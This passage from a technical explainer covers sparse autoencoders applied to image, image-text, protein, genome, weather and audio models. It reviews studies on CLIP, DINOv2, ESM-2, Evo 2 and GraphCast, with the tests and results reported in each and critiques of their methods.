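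For a chat model, an SAE trained on its base model may be good enough. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself. The gap in explained variance was larger, possibly because chat training adds features that have little effect on predicting the next token. The dictionaries for chat models in *Gemma Scope 2* or Qwen3-Instruct SAE are therefore a better choice for studying behaviour that comes from chat training, such as refusals.

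## Decomposing image models and image-text models

An SAE might decompose the vectors of a network that processes images, or it might describe images and text with one dictionary, so that the same latent fires on a photograph of a violin and on the word "violin". There is fairly good evidence that SAEs can do the first. The standard recipe mostly fails at the second, and researchers proposed three quite different remedies in 2026.

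### Patches instead of tokens

In a vision transformer, image patches take the place of text tokens. A 224 × 224 pixel image split into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch vectors. Many models add one more vector, the CLS token, which doesn't belong to any patch. It collects information from the whole image through attention, and classifiers often use only this vector.

Researchers interpret a latent trained on patch vectors by looking at the images that activate it most and shading each patch by the latent's activation. A latent for sand should be active on patches of beach and inactive on patches of water. These maps can mislead because a patch's vector also contains information from other patches, so something elsewhere in the image may have caused the activation. Changing one thing in a photograph is also harder than rewriting a sentence, so much of the evidence consists of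 selected images.

### Concepts in CLIP and DINOv2

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images paired with captions, with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images alone.

The training recipe is close to the early one for language models. The SAEs use ReLU with an L1 penalty and have 24,576 latents, 32 times the number of dimensions. They were trained on 100 million patch vectors from layer 11 of 12, produced as the models processed ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs. The researchers subtracted the mean and scaled each vector to length 1, and they started the decoder bias at the mean to guard against the dead latents that are common in some vision models. They tried three penalty weights and three learning rates, and chose among them by looking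 at the latents.

One CLIP latent fires on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another fires on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. Stevens and colleagues looked for the closest match to each in DINOv2's dictionary. The best candidate for Brazil fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. The best candidate for crashes didn't fire reliably on all the examples.

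The paper concludes that learning from captions gives CLIP abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, since captions name countries and accidents, but failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks it. DINOv2's dictionary might split Brazil across several latents or miss it. A classifier trained directly on DINOv2's vectors would be a better test.

### Editing a latent and watching the prediction

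Stevens and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect predictions. They changed a latent's activation, decoded the result and added back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that the edit was the only change to the vector. For CLIP, they trained a simple classifier to recognise 200 bird species from the summary vector, which it did with 79.9% accuracy. For DINOv2, they trained one to label each patch with what it shows. Turning latents down had these effects:

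| Model | Latent turned down | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| CLIP | Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| CLIP | Black necklace pattern | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| CLIP | Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |
| DINOv2 | Sand | Sand | Ground and water |
| DINOv2 | Bed | Bed | Pillow and table |

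The new species resemble the old ones but lack the colour or marking that the latent represents, which would be unlikely if the latents' descriptions were wrong. In the DINOv2 tests, the researchers turned the latent down in every patch, and the labels of unrelated objects barely changed. But turning down a latent for cars also removed a van.

All of these are chosen examples. They show that some latents in image models have the expected effect, but Stevens and colleagues don't report how often such edits work, or what happens when they turn down an unrelated latent that is equally active.

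### Concepts that need more than one direction

A latent has one direction and a strength, which suits a property that can be more or less present. But some visual properties are cyclic. The orientation of a curve, for example, returns to its starting point after 360 degrees, so a network might represent it as a circle.

Suppose the circle has radius 1 and lies in a plane, and only one latent can be active at a time. If a point is θ degrees from the latent's direction, the squared error is sin²θ. Keeping the error below 5% everywhere requires every point to be within about 13 degrees of a latent, so covering the circle takes 14 latents. Each would look like a detector for a narrow range of orientations, although the network has a single circular feature.

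Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that this happens in real vision models. Their alternative, the block-sparse featurizer, groups the dictionary's directions into blocks of b and chooses whole blocks instead of single latents:

x̂ = sum of D_g z_g over the k active blocks

D_g contains the b directions of block g, and z_g contains the block's b coordinates, which can be negative. The k blocks with the longest z_g are active. The length of z_g measures how strongly the concept is present, and the position of z_g within the block shows which version of the concept is present. With b = 1, the method is close to an ordinary TopK SAE. With b = 2, one block can cover the whole circle.

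The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are a good test because researchers had already studied them in detail. Individual neurons respond to narrow ranges of orientation with gaps between them. SAE latents fill most of the gaps, but each still covers only part of the full range of orientations. One 16-dimensional block stayed active at every orientation. Three patterns, which repeat every 360, 180 and 120 degrees, accounted for 89% of its variation. The 180-degree pattern would explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees.

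Fel and colleagues also built synthetic vectors by adding up points from known circles, spheres and other shapes. Their three block designs recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. This test favours blocks because the data follow the assumption behind them and the score measures how well a single unit reproduces each shape. One latent can't reproduce a circle, so a TopK SAE scores poorly even if several of its latents together reproduce the circle well.

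The results on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, are more informative because nobody designed its vectors to suit blocks. Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe a vector to a given accuracy. The total includes the bits for listing the active units, storing their coordinates and correcting the remaining error, plus a share of the bits for storing the dictionary.

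Blocks shorten the description mainly by making it shorter to list which elements are active. Choosing 8 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 64 bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE with the same number of active directions must choose 32 latents out of 4,000, which takes about 265 bits. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested. Even blocks with 16 dimensions used only about three on average. The typical concept in DINOv3 therefore seems to have a few dimensions, at least when the method allows concepts to have more than one.

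Two blocks in DINOv3 tracked lighting: one followed the amount of sunlight reaching an object, and the other followed the amount of shadow. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving a virtual sun, so that only the lighting changed. Both blocks responded on all twelve, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot.

Fel and colleagues then applied blocks to SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They asked for a picture of a pretzel and held the pretzel block at different positions while the model generated the image. Nearby positions gave similar pretzels, and distant ones gave different kinds. They show example images but no scores, and they didn't test an ordinary SAE, so the study is weak evidence about SAEs on image generators.

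The objection means that an ordinary SAE trained on images can have far more latents than there are concepts, and that researchers may mistake pieces of one feature for separate features. It doesn't mean that ordinary SAEs fail on images, since a latent for one range of orientations is still easy to interpret. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit language and video poorly.

### Images and captions in one space

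CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each produces a single vector. Training moves an image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. The model can then do zero-shot classification, which means classifying an image without further training, by finding which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", has the nearest vector.

If a picture of a dog and the word "dog" have similar vectors, one would expect an SAE trained on both to use the same latent for them. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that this is rare. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP and three other image-text models, using 600,000 vectors from a collection of captioned photographs called COCO. For each latent, they calculated:

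modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

A latent that averages 0.30 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.97. Almost all latents scored near 0 or 1, so they were active almost only on text or almost only on images. Changing the proportion of images in the training data changed how many latents of each kind the SAE learned, but the most heavily used latents stayed similar.

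Part of the reason is that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. But many of the latents' directions are nearly perpendicular to the ones that separate images from text, so these latents can represent meaning shared by both, not just whether the input is an image. To find related pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues score each image latent and text latent by how strongly they fire together on matching inputs, multiplied by the cosine similarity of their directions. A high score suggests that the two latents help connect a picture with its caption.

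Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They trained separate SAEs on CLIP's representations of images and captions, then compared the latents for 65 kinds of object, such as those in COCO's labels. The image and text directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of about 0.49 (an angle of roughly 61 degrees).

With directions that far apart, sharing a latent adds substantial reconstruction error. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of ρ, the best shared direction lies halfway between them and loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared length of each, or 25% at ρ = 0.5. Two separate latents lose nothing, so an SAE trained only to reconstruct its inputs will use two if it has enough latents. Otherwise, it merges directions that are close together, whether or not they mean the same thing.

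Some of the measured angle could come from the SAEs, since two SAEs trained on the same data also learn somewhat different directions. Lee and colleagues checked this by comparing latents that often fire together. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.17 between two image SAEs or two text SAEs, but 0.56 between an image SAE and a text SAE. Among the most reproducible latents, the distance between images and text was only about 0.27. The image and text directions seem to differ, but by less than the overall average suggests.

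### Encouraging shared latents during training

The first of the year's remedies came in January, when Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, added a penalty that makes it cheaper for an image and its caption to use the same latents. If latent i has activation fᵢ on the image and hᵢ on the caption, the penalty is:

λ × Σᵢ √(fᵢ² + hᵢ²)

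If the image and caption each activate one latent at strength 1, the sum is 2 when the latents differ and √2, or about 1.41, when they are the same. The SAE also has separate biases for images and captions, which can absorb a constant difference between them. In the full version, training randomly blocks the same 20% of latents for both members of a pair, so both can activate only the remaining 80%.

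The researchers tested the codes with zero-shot classification, comparing the latents active on an image with those active on each caption. If images and captions shared no latents, every comparison would give zero. These are the accuracies for CLIP on three standard sets of labelled images, with 8,192 latents and 32 active per input:

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
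| Standard TopK SAE | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| With the group-sparse penalty | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| With the penalty and blocking | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| Original CLIP vectors | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The method clearly helps, but on ImageNet the codes still lose almost half of CLIP's accuracy. On SigLIP2, another image-text model, ImageNet accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 48.1%. The number of SigLIP2 latents that fired on both images and text rose from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288. The threshold for this count is loose, because a latent only has to fire once on each kind of input in 10,000 pairs.

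Researchers can name latents more reliably with the SAE from Kaushik and colleagues. Researchers often name each latent after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to its direction, but this works badly for latents that only describe images. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blond hair and listed the latents that contributed most to its decision. The names included "cactus" and "polar bear" with the standard SAE, while most names with their SAE were phrases such as "blonde woman", which also pointed to the classifier's known tendency to associate blond hair with women.

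They also prove that if a dictionary gives images and captions no latents in common, a larger one exists in which every image shares some with its caption. But the proof constructs the larger dictionary by adding as many as one direction per image-caption pair. With millions of pairs, that dictionary would be far too large to use, so the proof has little bearing on SAEs of ordinary size.

### Training separately and matching afterwards

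Lee and colleagues responded to this method in June, arguing that forcing two different directions into one latent must damage reconstruction. They worked out when this happens for a single concept. For ρ = 0.5 and a concept that always has strength 1, separate latents give no error and a penalty of 2λ, while a shared latent gives a total error of 0.5 across the image and the caption and a penalty of about 1.22λ. Sharing therefore has the lower loss once λ is above about 0.65. Above about 1.22, switching the latent off gives the lowest loss.

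Their alternative has three steps:

1. Train one SAE on images and another on captions.
2. Run both on matching pairs, and measure the correlation between every image latent and every text latent.
3. Pair the latents one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and renumber the text latents to match.

The last step doesn't change any direction, so reconstruction stays exactly as good as before. Lee and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP, giving each the same total number of parameters. Recall@1 below is how often the first result is correct when searching COCO for an image's caption or a caption's image:

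| Method | Reconstruction error | Image to text, recall@1 | Text to image, recall@1 | ImageNet zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with the group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The reconstruction error is for COCO. Matching more than doubles recall@1 in both directions without adding error, while the group-sparse penalty raises the error by about 17%. But the group-sparse SAE scores slightly higher on ImageNet, and its lead grows with larger models. On a larger version of CLIP, it reached 45.0%, compared with 38.9% for the plain shared SAE and 35.9% for the matched SAEs, though the matched SAEs still had the best retrieval.

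The better method therefore depends on the task and the settings. With 64 active latents instead of 32, the group-sparse SAE was slightly ahead in finding captions for images (11.8% to 11.2%). Lee and colleagues describe their version of the group-sparse SAE as a shared SAE with the extra penalty, but they don't mention blocking latents, which improved results in Kaushik and colleagues' own tests.

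A more direct test was whether the image latent and the text latent that best detect the same kind of object were paired with each other. With matched SAEs, they were paired for 29 of the 65 kinds of object, fewer than half. The number was 16 with a plain shared SAE and 5 with the group-sparse penalty.

High retrieval scores don't guarantee good pairs of image and text latents. In one run, Lee and colleagues replaced the one-to-one matching with a rotation that mixes latents. Recall@1 for finding captions rose from 18.7% to 25.5%, but the rotation no longer linked each image latent to one text latent. The one-to-one matching is therefore more useful for understanding individual concepts, despite its lower score.

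### Making each latent cover one part of the picture

The third remedy applies to a different kind of model, Qwen2.5-VL, which is a language model that takes image patches as input alongside text tokens. Both pass through the same layers, so an SAE on the residual stream receives activations from both. Latents that respond to both text and images, like the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, are less surprising in such a model.

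In July, *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) focused on another problem: latents often fire on scattered, unrelated patches. A latent for a park bench, for example, may also fire on the grass. The method first groups an image's patches into regions, based on how strongly they attend to each other and how close together they are. Two extra penalties then encourage each latent to stay within one region and each region to use few latents.

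The first penalty is computed for each latent by counting its active patches in each region, taking the square root of each count, adding the results and squaring the total. A latent active on four patches of one region has a penalty of (√4)² = 4. If the four patches are in four different regions, the penalty is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16.

Liao and colleagues tested this on four layers, starting from a TopK SAE with 256 active latents. Explained variance stayed above 99%, while the number of active latents fell to between 180 and 215. They also measured how well each latent's active patches overlap with its best-matching region, as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. In layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Part of this improvement is expected, because the test regions come from the same grouping method as the training regions.

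They didn't report retrieval or zero-shot results, and explained variance on a language model's residual stream isn't comparable with reconstruction error on CLIP's vectors. Their closest measure of sharing comes from automated descriptions. One model described the image patches that activate a latent, and another summarised these descriptions and the latent's text examples, then judged whether the two summaries agree. Multiplying the share of latents that have both summaries by the share of those that agree gives the proportion with a consistent meaning in images and text:

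| Layer | Both summaries: standard | Both summaries: structured | Of these, agree: standard | Of these, agree: structured | Consistent overall: standard | Consistent overall: structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 34% | 23% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 48% | 33% | 37% | 25% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 40% | 32% | 35% | 22% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 55% | 31% | 32% | 20% | 18% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the rate of agreement, which rose in every layer. But far fewer latents had both summaries, so the proportion of all latents with a consistent meaning fell in three of the four layers. Many more latents responded only to images, and their share rose from 27% to 58% in layer 15. The penalties apply only to image patches, and they seem to have made latents better at describing parts of a picture partly by separating the latents from text.

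## Decomposing biological, weather and audio models

A person can interpret a latent in a language or image model by looking at what activates it. This fails for a genome model because, as Goodfire points out, nobody can understand a DNA sequence at a glance. Researchers instead compare latents with properties that scientists have already measured or annotated, such as where a protein binds zinc or where a hurricane was on a given day. Scientists didn't create these labels with SAEs in mind, so the labels provide an outside standard that text mostly lacks. But the labels are incomplete, so when a latent doesn't match a database, either could be wrong.

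### Two studies of a protein model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. ESM-2, a family of such models from Meta, learned by predicting hidden amino acids in natural proteins. The first detailed SAE study of it came from Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, followed with a larger model:

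| | Simon and Zou | Adams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in ESM-2 | 8 million | 650 million |
| Layers | All six | Several, from early to late |
| Sparsity rule | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Dictionary size | 10,240 | 4,096 when comparing layers |
| Training proteins | 5 million | 1 million |
| Labels | Annotated sites and regions | Protein families, measured properties |

The training recipes are the same as for language models. The main extra risk is dead latents, because many protein models have large constant offsets, which Simon and colleagues later identified as a cause.

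### Matching latents to a database

Simon and Zou used Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins whose entries experts have reviewed. They took 50,000 proteins and 433 kinds of annotation, which they call concepts, such as binding sites and zinc fingers. For each latent and concept, they calculated:

precision = share of the amino acids activating the latent that have the label

recall = share of the labelled regions in which the latent fires at least once

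F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is unusual here because it is calculated over whole regions instead of amino acids. One latent fires on only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It found those positions in all 45 test proteins and never fired elsewhere. Its recall would be 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02 if recall were calculated over amino acids, but both are 1 when it is calculated over regions. The region-based score is more suitable for a latent that detects a domain from a small part of it, but a high score doesn't mean that the latent marks where the domain begins and ends.

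A latent counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 in both halves of the data. These are the highest counts for any layer:

| | Neurons | SAE latents | SAE latents, shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Units matching a concept | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

*From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives 2,309 matching latents instead of 2,548, but the same figures for neurons and concepts.

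The counts of 46 neurons and 2,548 latents exaggerate the SAE's advantage, because the SAE has 32 times as many units. They are 14% of the neurons and 25% of the latents. The number of concepts matched is more informative, since hundreds of latents can match the same concept, but the SAE still has more chances to find a good match for each one. Simon and Zou also trained 20 SAEs per layer and kept the one that best matched the concepts on part of the data, whereas each layer has only one set of neurons. The SAE's advantage is probably real, but these counts don't measure its size precisely.

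### How many matches could be chance

With 10,240 latents and 433 concepts, there are about 4.4 million pairs to test in each layer. Simon and Zou tried five activation thresholds for each pair and kept the best. Even with a single threshold, a one-in-a-million coincidence would turn up about four times. Requiring the match to hold in a second set of proteins removes nearly all such coincidences if the two sets are independent.

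The two halves of the protein data may not be fully independent, because Simon and Zou divided the proteins at random and many are close relatives with nearly the same sequence. A latent that happens to fire on one member of a family will probably fire on its relatives in the other half too. Adams and colleagues reduced this problem by first filtering Swiss-Prot so that the remaining proteins had little sequence in common. They also tested each latent against only one protein family, that of the protein that activated it most, which leaves far fewer chances for a false match.

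A latent can also match a label for a trivial reason. Disulfide bonds, for example, join pairs of the amino acid cysteine. A latent that fires on every cysteine and nothing else would find every disulfide bond, and its F1 would pass 0.5 if more than a third of the cysteines had the label. Testing on new proteins wouldn't expose this, because the match would hold there too.

Simon and Zou addressed this by training new SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights (last column of the table), the same control that Bricken and colleagues used. Hundreds of the resulting latents each responded to a single kind of amino acid, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. So detecting amino acids isn't enough to match a concept, and the matches depend on something ESM-2 learned.

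### Latents for protein families

Adams and colleagues found that many latents are specific to one protein family. They counted a latent as family-specific if its activation could predict, with an F1 score above 0.7, whether a protein belongs to the family. One such latent fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that let bacteria resist penicillin, but only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. Other latents are general, such as one for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape.

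The number of family-specific latents was highest in the early-to-middle layers and fell towards the end of the model. SAEs with a lower k or a larger dictionary had more of them, so their share of a dictionary doesn't directly measure how much ESM-2 relies on families. Still, their existence fits earlier evidence that protein models store patterns shared by related sequences more than general principles of physics.

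Adams and colleagues trained linear classifiers and regressions to predict a protein's measured properties from each latent's average activation over the protein, then examined the latents with the largest weights. For proteins that end up in the cell nucleus, a top latent in layer 28 fires on a known transport signal, which is two clusters of lysine and arginine separated by a linker of 10 to 12 amino acids. The latent fires on both clusters even though the linker varies in length, so it isn't just matching a fixed string. For proteins that leave the cell, the top latent marks the point where the cell cuts off the export signal.

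Other latents predict properties through shortcuts. In layer 4, the top latent for predicting a helix detects proline, an amino acid that often appears at the ends of helices. No general helix latent seems to exist that early, which may be why predictions from early layers are worse. For heat resistance, many of the top latents respond to particular amino acids. One fires on glutamine, which biologists already knew to be less common in heat-resistant proteins. A regression on these latents therefore mostly measures amino acid composition.

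Larger models seem to give more latents that match known biology. A revised version of *InterPLM* reports substantially more concepts in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 than in the 8-million-parameter version. Parsan and colleagues, in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a further improvement at 3 billion parameters.

### Changing a latent in a protein

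Matching a label shows what a latent correlates with. To test whether latents also affect ESM-2's predictions, Simon and Zou used collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. Three latents fire on this repeating pattern. Simon and Zou gave the model a short sequence with a visible glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later, then increased the three latents' activations at the visible glycine only.

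The predicted probability of glycine rose at both the edited position and the hidden one. In longer sequences the effect continued over several further repeats, weakening each time. Three other latents, which fire on glycine in general, changed the prediction only where the researchers edited them. This comparison makes the result convincing because both sets of latents respond to glycine, but only the first encodes its spacing. But the pattern is about the simplest available, and Simon and Zou acknowledge that success is much harder to define for something like a binding site.

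Adams and colleagues changed family-specific latents and found that the model's output changed least at positions that evolution has conserved within the family. This is weaker evidence, because ESM-2 probably predicts conserved positions most confidently, so its output there might change little after any edit. Editing unrelated latents by the same amount would have tested that.

### Evo 2 and the prophage latent

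Evo 2 is a genome model trained on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, used an SAE to look for biological features in it. A reviewer's summary of the preprint describes the latents as a mix of known biological features and patterns that no database lists. Latent 19,746, which has since been tested independently, marks prophages, the DNA of viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome.

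Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, ran this latent over 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages. In others it was noisy everywhere, or fired in a few places that had nothing to do with prophages. They smoothed the signal, merged nearby peaks and compared the result with other methods. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones:

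| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| geNomad, a conventional detection tool | about 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's vectors | 0.680 |
| Classifier based on ProkBERT-mini, a much smaller genome model | 0.658 |
| Evo 2's prophage latent | 0.636 |

The latent does well given that neither Evo 2 nor the SAE was given prophage labels, while the classifiers learned from labelled examples. It clearly carries information about prophages across many species. But its performance is uneven, which shows why a few well-chosen genomes aren't enough to establish what a latent means. A researcher might call this one a prophage detector or discard it, depending on whether they saw only clean genomes or only noisy ones.

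*A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* trains new SAEs on Evo 2's vectors for the DNA around large insertions and deletions. It takes the vectors from layer 26, which Goodfire had used in its analysis, and looks for latents that distinguish real variants from sequencing errors. This distinction provides another external standard for judging the latents.

### A weather model

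GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current and previous states of the atmosphere, then uses its own predictions as input to forecast further ahead. It represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, called nodes, each with a vector of 512 numbers. In each of 16 layers, the nodes exchange information along the links of the mesh, and each node adds the result to its vector. So although GraphCast isn't a transformer, a node's vector works much like a token's residual stream.

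MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather records and trained SAEs on about 2.4 billion node vectors from layer 8. They first tried an L1 penalty, but a small set of latents fired on every input and most of the dictionary went unused. TopK with an auxiliary loss worked better and saved storage, since they had to keep only k activations per node. The SAE they examined most had 4,096 latents and a k of 32.

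Some latents follow the time of day or the season. Others fire on rainforests, deserts or the band of heavy rain near the equator. Two latents follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, even though GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it, but stress that they have shown only a correlation. Any latent that follows the polar seasons would correlate with sea ice to some extent.

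Several latents reflect the model's construction instead of the weather, firing in a pattern that matches its mesh. The mesh begins as a 20-sided solid whose faces are repeatedly divided, and the oldest nodes have more long-range links than the newest. Such a latent is easy to recognise as an artefact on a map, but an equivalent one in a protein model might be much harder to notice.

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained an SAE on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its latents also followed daily and seasonal cycles, because the weather data do, but they mostly fired on fixed regions of the globe. A latent that follows such a cycle is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that GraphCast learned something.

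### Finding and changing hurricanes

For three kinds of extreme weather, people had already marked where each event occurred on maps of the atmosphere. MacMillan and Ouellette tested how well each latent, on its own, predicted these labels at each node from 2019 to 2021. They did the same for GraphCast's neurons, meaning the entries of the node vectors:

| Event | Best latent | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|
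| Tropical cyclones | F1 of 0.48 | F1 of 0.01 |
| Atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) | Above 0.30 in all but one SAE | 0.30 |
| Atmospheric blocking (stalled weather patterns) | 0.1 | Not reported |

The best cyclone latent fires in every major ocean basin and follows individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021. Cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, so random guessing would score about 0.0002. The neuron scored 0.01, which the paper describes as pure guessing, but a detector that found 90% of cyclone nodes and gave false alarms at 2% of the others would score about the same. Part of the latent's advantage may be that it is exactly zero at most nodes, which keeps false alarms rare. For atmospheric rivers, a single neuron did nearly as well as many latents, perhaps because these rivers are closely tied to the amount of water vapour in the air.

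The failure on blocking is also useful evidence that searching thousands of latents for each event, as the researchers did, does not always produce a good match by luck.

They then tested whether the cyclone latent affects the forecast. They ran a ten-day GraphCast forecast from 28 August 2021, when Ida was rapidly strengthening. At each of the 40 steps, they multiplied the latent's activation in layer 8 by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and added back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Higher factors strengthened the winds and lowered the pressure, while lower factors weakened the storm. Except at the highest factor, where the storm grew without limit, Ida kept roughly its normal path and died out over land. Other cyclones responded similarly. These edits are much smaller than those on Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues held latents at several times their highest normal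 value. However, the effects of an edit can accumulate when it is repeated 40 times.

Weather also allows a test that has no real equivalent in language, which is whether the altered output obeys the laws of physics. Around the eye of a cyclone, the force from the pressure difference should roughly balance the forces from the wind's rotation:

g × (∂Z/∂r) = v²/r + fv

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the eye, v the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the eye, raising the wind from 50 to 55 metres per second requires a pressure gradient about 20% steeper. An edit that strengthened only the wind would fail this test. After moderate edits, the winds matched those calculated from the pressure. The edited forecasts also largely conserved mass and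 kept the normal relation between pressure, height and temperature.

This shows that changing one latent can produce a coherent, stronger storm, but not that the latent itself contains the physics. GraphCast learned from data in which wind and pressure almost always agree, so the eight later layers that process the edited vectors may repair an inconsistent edit, as MacMillan and Ouellette point out. Editing the vectors in a random direction, or through a latent unrelated to cyclones, would help distinguish the two explanations.

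### What would count as a match in audio

Audio latents are easier to check, because people can listen to the passages that activate them. Speech latents can also be checked against transcripts that mark the start and end of each phoneme, the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes words. Speech models commonly produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds, so a phoneme can span several vectors, just as a protein domain spans many amino acids.

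Suppose each instance of a phoneme lasts 80 milliseconds and spans four vectors, and a latent fires only on the first of them. If the latent never fires elsewhere, its precision is 1. Its recall is 0.25 when counted by vector, which gives an F1 of 0.4, but both recall and F1 are 1 when counted by phoneme. A good test would also compare different speakers and recording conditions, since a latent that seems to respond to a vowel may instead respond to one person's voice or pitch.

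### When a latent and the labels disagree

Some apparent errors are missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. One latent that Simon and Zou studied fires on a single conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a group of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and InterPro, another database, listed a Nudix motif for the exception. A second latent helped identify a missing label for a domain found in protein-cutting enzymes, and InterPro confirmed this label too. A third suggested binding sites in several enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, but these sites still need checking.

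The first two cases correct Swiss-Prot rather than reveal something new, since another database already had the information. Reviewers of *InterPLM* on the website PREreview asked whether an ordinary search for similar sequences would also have found the missing labels. Without that comparison, it is unclear what the SAE adds for annotation.

Selected cases can also make missing labels seem more common than they are. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed the genes in all 305 regions that at least two of their genome-model detectors had flagged as prophages but that weren't in the reference data. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, or seemed unlikely to be prophages. So the reference data had gaps, but most of the disagreements weren't clearly due to missing labels.

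Swiss-Prot concepts covered fewer than 20% of the latents in Simon and Zou's SAEs, so most latents had no label to check an interpretation against. This is partly because biologists have annotated so little. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025.

To describe the rest, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a selection of proteins with their database entries and each latent's activations. Claude then predicted how strongly other proteins would activate the latent. Over 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72, and it was about the same whether or not the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This suggests that many unlabelled latents follow a consistent pattern. But Claude could see the new proteins' database entries and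 predicted only the highest activation in each protein, so a description might identify the right protein family without identifying what the latent responds to.

A latent can fire on a consistent pattern that has no biological meaning. Adams and colleagues found one that fires mainly on long runs of the amino acid alanine and helps predict whether a protein sits in the cell membrane. They know of no reason why such runs would matter there. The latent could reflect a bias in the training data, a flaw in the SAE or ESM-2, or an unknown mechanism.

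Laboratory measurements can help test whether a latent reflects a protein's function. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses experiments in which biologists made many altered versions of a protein and measured how well each one worked. The SAE was trained without these results. Proteins tended to lose more of their function when a mutation weakened a latent for an annotated function at more positions. These latents already had labels, but researchers could test unlabelled ones in the same way.

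*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* provides candidates for such a test. In nanobodies (small antibody fragments), latents associated with high melting temperatures marked known stabilising features, as well as amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Researchers could mutate those amino acids and a similar number that the latents don't mark, then compare the melting temperatures.

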